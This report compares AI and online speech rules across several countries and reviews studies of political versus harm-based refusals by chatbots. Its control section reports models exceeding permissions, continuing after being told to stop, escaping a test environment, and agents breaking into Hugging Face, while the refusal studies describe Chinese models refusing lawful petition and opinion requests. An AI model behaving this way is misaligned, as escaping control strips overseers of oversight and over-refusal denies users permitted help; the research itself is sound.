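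Other British laws still regulate speech. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to deal with illegal content, and the UK government's list of such content includes foreign interference and stirring up hatred as well as terrorism and fraud. The Act covers more than 130 priority offences, and recent legislation lets ministers bring more AI services under it, according to CADE's *Ofcom outlines broader enforcement priorities under UK Online Safety Act*.

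Foreign interference is the most political of these offences. Before the Act passed, Ofcom, the regulator, explained that services would have to assess and reduce the risk of state-linked interference. A secret campaign by a foreign intelligence service is a real harm, but a government could be tempted to blame one for any embarrassing story. The law makes that difficult because prosecutors have to show both a link to a foreign power and improper conduct, such as coercion or misrepresentation. Ofcom has told members of Parliament that this high threshold makes the rule hard to enforce, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with Ofcom relating to disinformation* (2026).

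The Act also has an offence for false messages, which contrasts with the Chinese category "false and harmful information" because the sender must know that the message is false and intend it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. Someone who wrongly but sincerely disputes an official death toll does not commit the offence. Section 17 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) also requires the largest services to take account of the importance of free expression on democratic matters when they moderate content. Chinese providers have no comparable duty to protect political argument.

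### The European Union and the charge of censorship

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, where Vice President JD Vance told European leaders that they were suppressing their citizens' speech. American complaints have since focused on the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms.

Article 34 of the Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four groups of "systemic risks". These are illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including free expression; harm to "civic discourse", elections and public security; and harm to health, children and people's wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

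The civic discourse clause protects voters and public debate, and does not mention any government or party. Its weakness is that the Act does not define "civic discourse". Anyone would agree that fake polling-station addresses damage an election, but whether a flood of angry posts about immigration harms civic discourse or is part of it depends largely on who is judging.

In a July 2025 staff report, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the Act a foreign censorship threat. One of their better pieces of evidence was a Commission workshop that May, where an exercise about anti-Muslim posts treated the sentence "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. They also argue that a company facing fines on this scale will delete lawful posts to be safe, and that it may apply one set of rules worldwide. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, wrote to Elon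 Musk about the Act just before Musk's live interview with Trump on X, which gave them another example. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton and four other Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor.

The Commission replies that the Act does not make any opinion illegal. National laws and other EU laws determine what is illegal, and the Act sets out how platforms must handle it. Two enforcement cases partly support this, since they mostly concern deception, openness and abuse. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, which began with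 sexual images that users had made of real people without consent.

Still, the reply is less reassuring where national law is political. Germany punishes an insult against a politician more severely than an ordinary insult if it could make the politician's public work much harder. A platform that removes such a post under the Act applies a rule that gives people in power extra protection. The critics are right that the Act can lead a global platform to apply a questionable national law. But they go too far when they equate the Act with Chinese censorship, because a user whose post is removed must receive reasons under Article 17, can complain to the platform, and can then go to an independent dispute body or a court.

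The rules for advanced AI models are a separate matter, and they are much less political. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and singles out four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
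- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The first three would fit easily into Kyle's letter. Harmful manipulation needs more care because the code connects it with damage to democratic processes. But the code defines it by method and scale, as using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. An evaluator can test whether a model deceives people without asking which party gains. A government could still abuse the category by labelling an opponent's ordinary campaigning as manipulation, so it is mixed at the edge, though far narrower than civic discourse.

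Earlier drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, and digital rights groups objected when the drafters removed it. As in Britain, a list that is easier to agree on leaves out some harms to people. Signatories must still look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code does not name those in the same way.

Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security and complained that other parts would damage innovation, which suggests that companies can accept the safety part and reject the rest. Signing also makes it easier for xAI to prove that it complies with a binding law, so it is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the chapter. But Musk is among the loudest critics of the Digital Services Act, so xAI's signing does show that someone can call European platform rules censorship and accept the code's list of four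 risks in the same year.

### Turkey, Russia, Vietnam and India

In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts on X. The chatbot had answered Turkish users with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors opened an investigation. Grok also posted praise of Hitler in English that week, and xAI deleted those posts itself, so the product was faulty by most standards.

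The Turkish response is political because the criminal code punishes insulting the president more heavily than insulting an ordinary person. The penalty is one to four years in prison for insulting the president, under Article 299, and three months to two years for insulting an ordinary person, under Article 125. Protecting everyone from insults is harm prevention, but the heavier penalty protects the office of president. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in the case of a man convicted over Facebook posts that Article 299 violated free expression and that Turkey should change it. Turkey kept the article, so users can still be charged under it even after another user has won at the court.

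Russia punishes factual claims as well as insults. Since March 2022 its criminal code has set prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces. The wording resembles the British offence, but Russian courts have treated the Defence Ministry's account as the truth. Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow district councillor, was sentenced to seven years for saying at a council meeting that children were dying in Ukraine. Since September 2025 people in Russia can also be fined for deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist content. Many people now search through chatbots, so a rule like this could apply to a user's question as well as a model's answer.

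Vietnam has come closest to combining harm prevention and political control in a single AI law. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in effect since March 2026, sorts systems by risk, much as the EU does, and bans the exploitation of vulnerable people. It also bans the use of AI to make or spread fake content that seriously endangers national security or social order. That clause could cover a forged mobilisation order, but in Vietnam it could also cover political speech. Article 117 of the penal code already makes it a crime to produce or spread information against the state, with sentences of up to 20 years, and courts and prosecutors answer to the same party. A foreign tester could use the law's risk levels but would have to treat its clause on fake content as political until Vietnamese officials showed what they test for.

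In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a user that some experts had described Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March, India's technology ministry told large platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to the public. The ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later, after the industry protested.

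The ministry had also tried to give an official fact-checking unit the power to mark online statements about the central government's business as "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that left such statements up risked losing their legal immunity. Kunal Kamra, a comedian, challenged the rule, and the Bombay High Court struck it down in September 2024. But a year later the Karnataka High Court sided with the government, rejecting X's case against a portal that officials use to send removal requests. Since February 2026 platforms have had only three hours to obey an official removal order, so they have little reason to defend criticism of Modi, even though it is legal.

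### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

The table sets these systems beside China's main standard for chatbots.

| Rule | Who can be punished | Where someone can challenge it | Is criticism of the government itself an offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rules | Vendors, by losing a contract | Contract disputes | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services, and senders of knowingly false and harmful messages | Courts | No |
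| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms | Platform, dispute bodies, courts | No, but some national laws give politicians extra protection |
| Indian platform rules | Platforms, by fines or loss of immunity | Courts, with mixed results | No |
| Turkish Article 299 | Individuals, up to 4 years in prison | Courts, including Strasbourg | Insulting the president is |
| Russian law on the armed forces | Individuals, up to 15 years in prison | Courts that follow the official account | Yes, on the war |
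| Vietnamese Article 117 | Individuals, up to 20 years in prison | Courts under Party leadership | Yes |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers, through registration | Complaint to the provider | Yes, when it counts as subversion or harms the national image |

The rules are most alike in their wording. "Ideological dogmas", "civic discourse", "social order" and "national image" all leave the meaning to whoever enforces the rule. Under any of these rules, a company that cannot tell where the limit is will stay well inside it. American officials make this argument about European law, and it applies equally to a vendor that does not know which answers a federal agency will find ideological.

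The systems differ less than one might expect in what they publish. All of the laws in the table are public, including the Russian and Vietnamese ones, and any secrecy is usually in the tests. Chinese companies do not publish their blocked keywords, and GSA's clause lets American officials assess a model for "other factors determined by the Government", which a vendor cannot look up in advance.

Developers also restrict political answers without any such order. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia with questions about 2,371 political figures. It found refusals or notable omissions across the group, mostly fitted to the provider's home audience. The models date from 2024, and the researchers note that they often could not tell whether an omission was deliberate. The results caution against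 assuming that omissions reflect harm prevention in Western models but politics in Chinese ones.

The similarity does not extend to punishments or court challenges. An American vendor that violates the neutrality principle loses a customer but can keep selling the same model to everyone else, while a Russian who disputes the official account of the war can be imprisoned for years. In India, Kamra won a court case against the government over a rule about what counts as false. Nobody has won a similar case against the Chinese Communist Party's account of the country's history.

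For cooperation, it matters most whether a rule makes criticism itself an offence. If it doesn't, officials can usually remove the political part and still have something to enforce, as GSA did when it dropped most of the neutrality language and kept the duty to be accurate. That wouldn't work for a rule like Article 117, because the criticism is the offence and nothing would be left to enforce.

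## Which harms can rival states define in the same way?

American and Chinese documents on AI name many of the same risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 of these documents in their original languages to find subjects the two governments could usefully discuss. It finds at least moderate overlap on seven of the eight risks it tracks, with privacy the exception. None of the eight concerns criticism of the government, so the comparison leaves out the subject on which the two countries probably differ most.

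The team collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. It left out international declarations because it wanted to see how each country describes AI risks to a domestic audience. Researchers read the texts line by line and marked 430 passages, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Two of them independently graded the overlap between the countries on each subject, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They graded overlap as "strong" if most or all of the passages agreed, and "moderate" if the passages partly agreed but differed in important ways.

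Only two risks got the top grade: too little information for users about how systems work, and unreliable systems. Both are so general that states concede little by agreeing on them. NIST, for example, defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure". A chatbot that keeps to the official account of history meets that definition in China because it does what the government requires.

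Siddiqui and colleagues grouped weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and self-copying AI into a single category, "dangerous capabilities", and gave it a moderate grade for overlap. Within that category, they judged the overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to be "quite strong", but found little Chinese concern about AI that is good at persuading people.

Some of the evidence is now weaker. Much of the American material comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in effect, and some of the Chinese material on weapons comes from the sentence that the drafters of China's chatbot standard later removed. The American concern has continued without the order, however. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the security research centre at Tsinghua University, describes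 them in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) as emphasising cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use.

### Harms with a victim and a physical or criminal effect

Rival states can most easily agree on how to define a harm when a tester can describe it by its effect on people. For example, a pathogen infects people, a cyberattack shuts down a hospital, and a fraudster empties a bank account. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in China, already uses the same risk categories for Chinese and American models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the organisation tracks 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Three of the four risks in the EU's code of practice fall into these categories.

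Two governments can agree on a harm and still measure it differently. In 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, tested AI models on hazardous chemicals. Siddiqui and colleagues found that it classified this topic under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. Such a test checks whether a model produces forbidden text. Biden's executive order focused on how much more AI would help a would-be attacker than the internet alone.

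The two methods can give opposite results. A model that repeats a textbook's account of a dangerous reaction might fail the first test and pass the second. A model that never recites a recipe but helps someone fix a failed experiment might do the reverse. Measuring the extra help a model gives reflects the harm better, but it is harder to do.

Official attention is also uneven. China's arms control white paper addressed the danger of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but not cyber misuse or AI's role in other weapons of mass destruction, according to AI Safety in China.

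China and the United States would both count an attack on a power grid as a harm, but each worries about attacks by the other. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. An American order restricting investment abroad cites the same fear about rivals' cyber capabilities.

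Rival states can more easily agree on a definition that covers only criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks agreed in May 2026 would aim to keep powerful models away from such groups. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Even this definition would need a clause on software that bypasses internet blocks, because the Chinese authorities restrict it and many Americans regard it as an ordinary privacy tool.

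The victim's loss is the main thing that distinguishes fraud from political speech. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials and gain access to people's accounts or money. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Chinese and foreign experts wrote for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites these campaigns. A comedian who clones an official's voice for a sketch takes nothing from anyone, so a definition based on theft by deception would not cover the sketch.

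Sexual images of children and encouragement to suicide are also easy to describe without politics, but a joint test would have to separate them from related content. China's chatbot standard has no separate entry for sexual images of children, which presumably fall under its ban on pornography. American testers could adopt the part of that ban that covers children and leave out the part that covers adults. For suicide, the two sides could agree to test whether a chatbot urges a depressed user to die, and leave out questions about assisted dying, which is legal in some American states.

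### Shared words with different contents

Some terms appear in both countries' rules, or in those of other rivals, but cover different things. The cases below are examples, and officials might decide some of them differently.

| Term | Both sides would include | Only one side would include |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism and extremism | A plan to bomb a railway station | A public artwork judged to be extremist (China) |
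| Disinformation | A fake video of a candidate withdrawing from an election | An answer that Taiwan never became a democracy (United States) |
| Hate | A call to attack members of a religious minority | A joke that people from one province are thieves (China) |
| Manipulation | A chatbot that tricks a lonely man out of his savings | An honest argument that persuades thousands to sign a petition (China) |
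| Protection of minors | Sexual messages to a 12-year-old | Telling a gay 15-year-old that nothing is wrong with him (Russia) |

In the phrase "terrorism and extremism", "extremism" is the harder term for rival states to agree on, because it is a judgment about someone's beliefs. Terrorism involves an act, so a tester can check whether a model helps to plan it. A joint test could drop both words and list acts instead, such as planning to kill civilians, much as several treaties list offences like hijacking.

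Disinformation is harder to define in the same way because somebody has to decide what is true. The World Internet Conference uses the more neutral term "information integrity". Its example is a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election that showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Almost anyone would call that video harmful, but the conference's definition covers any content that undermines the "accuracy, consistency and reliability" of information. The word "consistency" could extend it to an accurate eyewitness report that contradicts an official statement.

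In the table's Taiwan case, an American evaluator would probably mark the answer as false, because CAISI's tests of Chinese models count Communist Party narratives. But a Chinese evaluator might mark the opposite answer as a threat to national unity.

Xiao lists AI-generated disinformation as a subject for cooperation, along with watermarks and other ways of recording where content came from. Those tools are a better place to start than judging content, because a watermark can show that a machine made a video without anyone ruling on its message.

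Definitions of hate overlap more. Siddiqui and colleagues found that documents from both countries mention bias by race or ethnicity, sex, and religion or belief. The Chinese standard adds other grounds, including the region a person comes from. Baichuan, a Chinese developer, acknowledges that its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China. This is more a gap in knowledge than a political dispute, and countries could help fill it by exchanging examples.

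The two sides have different worries about manipulation. American developers worry that AI could become unusually good at changing people's minds. Chinese regulators pay special attention to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, even if nobody is deceived. A shared definition would have to require deception or coercion, as in the case of the stolen savings, and exclude persuasion by honest argument.

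Xiao describes systemic risks, a category that includes the protection of children, as perhaps the least politically sensitive area for talks between China and the United States. That may be right for those two countries, but other states may define the protection of children differently. Russia presented its 2013 ban on "propaganda" about gay relationships as a measure to protect minors. A list of specific acts, such as grooming a child or encouraging self-injury, would be safer than the general phrase.

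### Offences against the state

Subversion, separatism and damage to the national image can occur without harming anyone but the state. The first two can involve violence, but a list of harms to people already covers it. A plan to storm a parliament with guns or set off a car bomb for a separatist cause is a plan to kill people, whatever the attackers' political aims.

Apart from violent acts, subversion, separatism and damage to the national image cover little that both sides would include in a joint list. A call for multi-party elections is ordinary politics in the United States but can count as subversion in China. Scotland held a lawful referendum on independence in 2014, but the Chinese authorities would treat a campaign for one in Tibet as separatism. It is hard to think of a case of damage to the national image that both sides would include unless it also involved fraud or a threat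 to someone's safety. States can therefore leave all three headings out of the list without giving up any protection against violence.

Two rival governments could define the leaking of military secrets in the same way and still have no reason to prevent it together. Both punish people who leak their secrets, and either would be alarmed by a model that revealed one of its own missile designs, but each would be pleased to learn the other's designs.

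### Who controls a "controllable" AI?

"Loss of control" looks like a strong candidate for a shared definition, since no government wants a machine that ignores its operators. China's 2024 framework included a scenario in which AI obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. The 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control.

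In the same speech, Xiao reports, Xi also called for AI that is "secure and controllable". TC260 repeats both phrases in version 3.0 of the framework. "Human control" at least means that a human is in charge, but "secure and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*) leaves open who is. China's National Security Law of 2015 already applied the phrase to core network technology and important information systems, partly to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

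In some Chinese documents, "control" clearly means a person's control over a machine. TC260 lists models that refuse users' instructions as a risk. China's guidelines on AI agents leave the final decision to the user, which is some evidence against reading every mention of control as state control. According to China Daily, Hong Yanqing, the professor who helped draft the February 2024 safety document, also explains "controllable" as keeping AI under human control.

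Elsewhere the meaning is less clear. TC260 lists as a safety risk the fact that companies alone design the safeguards of closed models, so outsiders cannot easily audit them and users cannot adjust them. Users can have good reasons to want adjustable safeguards. After OpenAI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, studied the attack with a Chinese open model because more restricted American models were less useful. But a government that wants a foreign chatbot to follow its speech rules would also object to safeguards it cannot change.

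Human control and state control of an AI differ when a user asks for something the state forbids. If a model does exactly what its user asks and writes a banned leaflet, the user has full control and only the state has lost it. But if an agent keeps running after its operator orders it to stop, Chinese and American testers would both call that a loss of control. As Sheehan and Singer argue, an AI beyond human control is also beyond the Party's control, but a model can escape the Party's control while still obeying its user.

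A joint definition should therefore name the person in control, and could cover systems that ignore, evade or disable an instruction from whoever is authorised to operate them. Testers on both sides already look for this behaviour. According to the World Internet Conference, some models tested by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance exceeded their permissions or carried on after a human told them to stop. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at UK AISI. Scientists from China and Western countries have also proposed "red lines" against AI that copies itself or deceives regulators.

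This definition lets each country decide who may operate a system, and in China the state could claim that authority for itself. Rival states can still share a test, because the definition only requires the system to obey whoever is authorized to operate it.

Two states can agree on how to define a danger without both considering it urgent. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major Chinese think tank with ties to the state accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk.

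### Sorting by type or by severity

Negotiators could define the common core by listing types of harm or by setting a minimum severity. A false report of a disease outbreak is a difficult case for both methods.

Suppose a model writes a post falsely claiming that plague has broken out in a city and that the hospitals are hiding it. People might be crushed while trying to leave, or poison themselves with supposed cures. A list of types that leaves out disinformation would miss this post, but if the list includes false reports about public health, officials can use it against someone who is telling the truth. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about patients with what he called SARS, and police reprimanded him for making untrue statements. The illness was a new one, later named Covid-19, so he had the name wrong but was right about the danger.

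AI harms have no common unit like those for radiation, so a severity threshold may not spare rival states arguments over definitions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international system for classifying AI risks and gives the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale as a model. Experts rate nuclear accidents on that scale partly by how much radioactive material escapes and how large a dose people receive, both of which they can measure without judging the government that runs the reactor.

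China's own grading scheme shows the difficulty of defining harms in the same way. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a scheme with five levels, from low to "extremely serious", in which the grade depends partly on how widely people use a system. Wide use makes most failures worse, but it also raises the grade of a popular chatbot that tells forbidden jokes, even though nobody is hurt.

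The severity of the plague post depends on how people react, which nobody knows when the model writes it. It might reach only three readers, or it might cause a city to evacuate. If the threshold counts expected unrest, a government that puts political stability first can give a true report the highest severity grade. If it counts only confirmed deaths, tests before a model's release can't count the post, because any deaths would come later. A high threshold would also exclude most fraud and child abuse, where each crime may have a single victim. The United States and China face a version of this problem in their planned warning channel for AI incidents. In mid-November, it was still unclear what would trigger an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

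The two methods work better together. The sides could list acts and then rank the results by deaths, injuries, money lost and hours without essential services, but not by unrest or embarrassment. For the outbreak, the act could be forging a notice from a real hospital. A tester can check whether a model produced the forgery without needing to know whether anyone is ill. This rule would not have covered Li, because he forged nothing.

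The drawback is that the common core would not cover someone who invents an outbreak and posts about it under their own name. A country that wants to test for such posts could do so in a national module, an extra part of the test that other countries need not recognise.

### The everyday harms that remain outside

One objection to a narrow core is that it ignores most of what happens to users. The World Internet Conference cites a count of AI incidents and hazards in the news, kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The count rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It includes deepfake fraud, false content and disputes over automated decisions. News coverage is an imperfect measure, and the count includes potential harms as well as actual ones, but a core limited to pathogens, cyberattacks and runaway AI would miss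 many of these cases.

The objection is a good reason to include fraud, child sexual abuse and encouragement to suicide, which are common and easy to define. It is a weaker reason to include everything else, because states don't need each other's help with every harm they can define in the same way. In one experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, an AI tutor that gave direct answers improved their practice results in mathematics. When the researchers took it away, those students scored about 17 percent lower in the exam than students who had never used AI. Officials in Beijing and Washington could easily agree on how to measure that harm, but either government could deal with it in its own schools without the other's help.

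Products sold abroad are different because a faulty model can hurt people its home regulator has little reason to protect. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest handling commercial product safety in discussions on technical standards, separate from national security. Everyday failures would fit better in those discussions than in talks about weapons. Bias in automated decisions would still be difficult to address, since each importing country would have to supply its own examples of unfair treatment and persuade the exporter to test for them.

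## Can political refusals be told apart from harm refusals in AI models?

A single refusal rarely shows whether its purpose is political control or harm prevention. Researchers learn more by sending a model pairs of requests that differ in one respect, such as the country they concern. These tests show a strong political pattern in several Chinese models and a weaker one in some American models. However, counting refusals doesn't detect slanted answers that a model gives without refusing.

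### Why one refusal reveals so little

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model declined to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square and described itself as an assistant designed to give "helpful and harmless responses". A model could use the same words to refuse a question about nerve gas, so this wording alone does not show whether a refusal is political or meant to prevent harm.

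Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or add separate software that blocks them. A model also sometimes refuses because it lacks the information to answer.

The form of a refusal gives some clue to its source. In their test on political figures, Noels and colleagues took an error message, or an identical stock reply to different questions, as a sign of a filter, and refusals in varied wording as a sign of training. Varied wording is an unreliable sign, because some models refused when they had not recognised the name. A model from the French company Mistral, for example, refused when the question misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress.

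Testers can rule out a company's filter as the cause of a refusal by downloading the model and running it themselves. Naseh and colleagues did this with R1, and it still refused, so at least some of its refusals come from training. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

Ignorance is easier to rule out when a model writes down its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning may include information that the answer omits. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of R1, found that the model's reasoning and final answer often differed on politically sensitive subjects, especially when a question mentioned the Chinese government.

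Even when testers know the source of a refusal, they may not know its purpose. In tests by Noels and colleagues, a version of Google's Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries. Google may have wanted to avoid mistakes and quarrels about politicians rather than obey a government.

Models can also apply a harm-prevention rule, such as refusing to write election disinformation, unevenly across political sides. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* tested older models, three of which refused a significant number of requests. All three were much more likely to refuse when told to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one.

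### Comparing political and ordinary harms

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether Chinese models are especially likely to refuse political requests or are more cautious in general. Its main comparison used four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

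Each model received 58 political and 58 non-political harmful requests in English. The political requests came from a set about helping authoritarian rule and covered subjects such as election manipulation, military coups and ethnic persecution. The non-political requests covered subjects such as computer intrusion, harassment and illegal goods. The researchers chose requests so that the two sets were about equally severe overall, but they did not pair individual requests.

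They then calculated a "difference in differences", which removes the effect of general caution. The refusal rates in this example are invented:

| | Political requests refused | Non-political requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 70% | 80% |
| American models | 45% | 75% |
| Gap | 25 points | 5 points |

The Chinese models in the example are 5 points more cautious about ordinary harms. If they were just more cautious in general, the gap on political requests should also be about 5 points. The actual gap is 25 points, so the difference in differences is 25 − 5 = 20 points.

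Liu and colleagues found a difference of 18.4 points in the real data. To see how easily chance could produce a difference that large, they assumed that a model's country of origin had no effect. The label "Chinese" would then be arbitrary, and any four of the eight models could carry it. There are 70 possible groups of four.

When the researchers repeated the calculation for all 70 groupings, about 17 (24 percent, p = 0.243) gave a result at least as large as the real one. To pass the usual 5 percent threshold, the real grouping would have needed to rank in the top three.

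This doesn't show that Chinese and American models treat political requests alike. A difference of 18 points would matter if it were real, but with only eight models, it could be due to which ones the researchers happened to pick. The eight models gave more than 900 answers, and asking them more questions would not help much because all the answers from one model reflect the same training. A comparison between countries needs more models, preferably from more companies.

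The result also depends heavily on two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. The estimate is 16.8 points without GPT-4o and −0.9 without either model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, added as a ninth Chinese model, the estimate is 13.1.

Even with a larger sample, most refusals in this test would be harm prevention despite their political subject, because refusing to help someone rig an election or persecute a minority protects people. A clear result would have shown that Chinese models are especially likely to refuse requests on political subjects, but not that their refusals protect the government.

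### Changing only the country

Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment that comes much closer to isolating political content control. A user claiming to be an ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and peaceful, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion piece. The subjects include the minimum wage, pension reform and election procedures. Each request has three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differ only in the cities and government they name.

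| Share of requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

General caution can't explain the gap, because each model received all three versions. Errors in sorting the answers are also unlikely to explain it. AI reviewers did most of the sorting, but people who checked a sample of 480 answers found a similar gap, 77.3 percent against 21.6 percent.

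One possible harm-prevention motive is protecting the user, since organising a protest in China can get a person arrested. This could explain some of the American models' refusals. It is less convincing for the Chinese models, which also refused about a quarter of the requests set in democracies, where a petition carries little risk. A developer worried about users could also have the model warn them and then help.

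The Chinese models were most reluctant to help people act together. They refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise others, compared with 32.6 percent of requests to write or research alone. They even refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise in support of the government. Similarly, earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. A general aversion to organising explains only part of this, since the gap was just 8 points for requests about non-political events such as a charity book drive. This comparison uses only four models, so it is less certain than the effect of naming China.

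The models were stricter than that priority requires. They refused 41.7 percent of requests to express opposition without organising anyone. When the researchers asked the models only to classify such requests, three of the four correctly identified them as not involving mobilisation 95 percent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests about political organising in China. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may refuse too much because a forbidden answer is worse for the companies than an unnecessary refusal. They cannot rule out effects from training data or from safety training on other harms.

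In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about democracies shrank from 62 points to 18.4. The latter figure matches the main estimate only by coincidence. The gap shrank partly because the models gave vague or heavily qualified help more often in Chinese, in 23 percent of political answers compared with 2 percent in English. If those answers count as failures to help, the gap rises to 32.3 points.

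The models that refused most often were not the hardest to circumvent, so a high refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined user.

### Why other studies reach different answers

The peer-reviewed study *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found a much clearer difference between countries. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

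Most of the disagreement with the matched-prompt test comes from what the researchers asked. Explaining who a dissident is requires ordinary facts, so there is little reason to refuse the question as harmful. American models almost always answer such questions, but many refuse to help with a coup.

Pan and Xu also compared the models on 30 less sensitive topics. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller there, so weaker technology or general caution cannot account for all of the gap on sensitive topics. The language of the question mattered less than where the model came from. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one in the study released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference.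 Pan and Xu do not claim to show that the rules caused the refusals.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They built 3,600 political prompts, half from posts removed or withheld on X and half from a collection of prompts sensitive in China, which they adapted to six countries. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the American company Meta, had the highest refusal rate of the seven models, at 63 percent. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused 39 percent and GPT-4o 37 percent. The researchers concluded that refusals do not differ by the country a prompt concerns.

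That conclusion is too strong for their own results. The models refused prompts about China and Russia most and prompts about the United States and France least. However, a model that often refused prompts about one country usually did so for the others.

Naseh and colleagues examined what appears to be the same collection of China-sensitive prompts and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. A study that uses them will therefore count many ordinary harm refusals by Western models as political.

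Yadav and colleagues tried to remove the harmful part by asking each model only whether it could answer questions about the topic. Refusals fell to 7 percent for GPT-4o and 5 percent for Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate still appeared to be 27 percent, but 87 percent of its replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, so that rate is based on about one reply in eight.

In the same test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.9 percent of these milder questions, while a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output refused 11.8 percent. This suggests that a model can learn political refusals from another model's answers, although the extra training may also have changed its behaviour in other ways.

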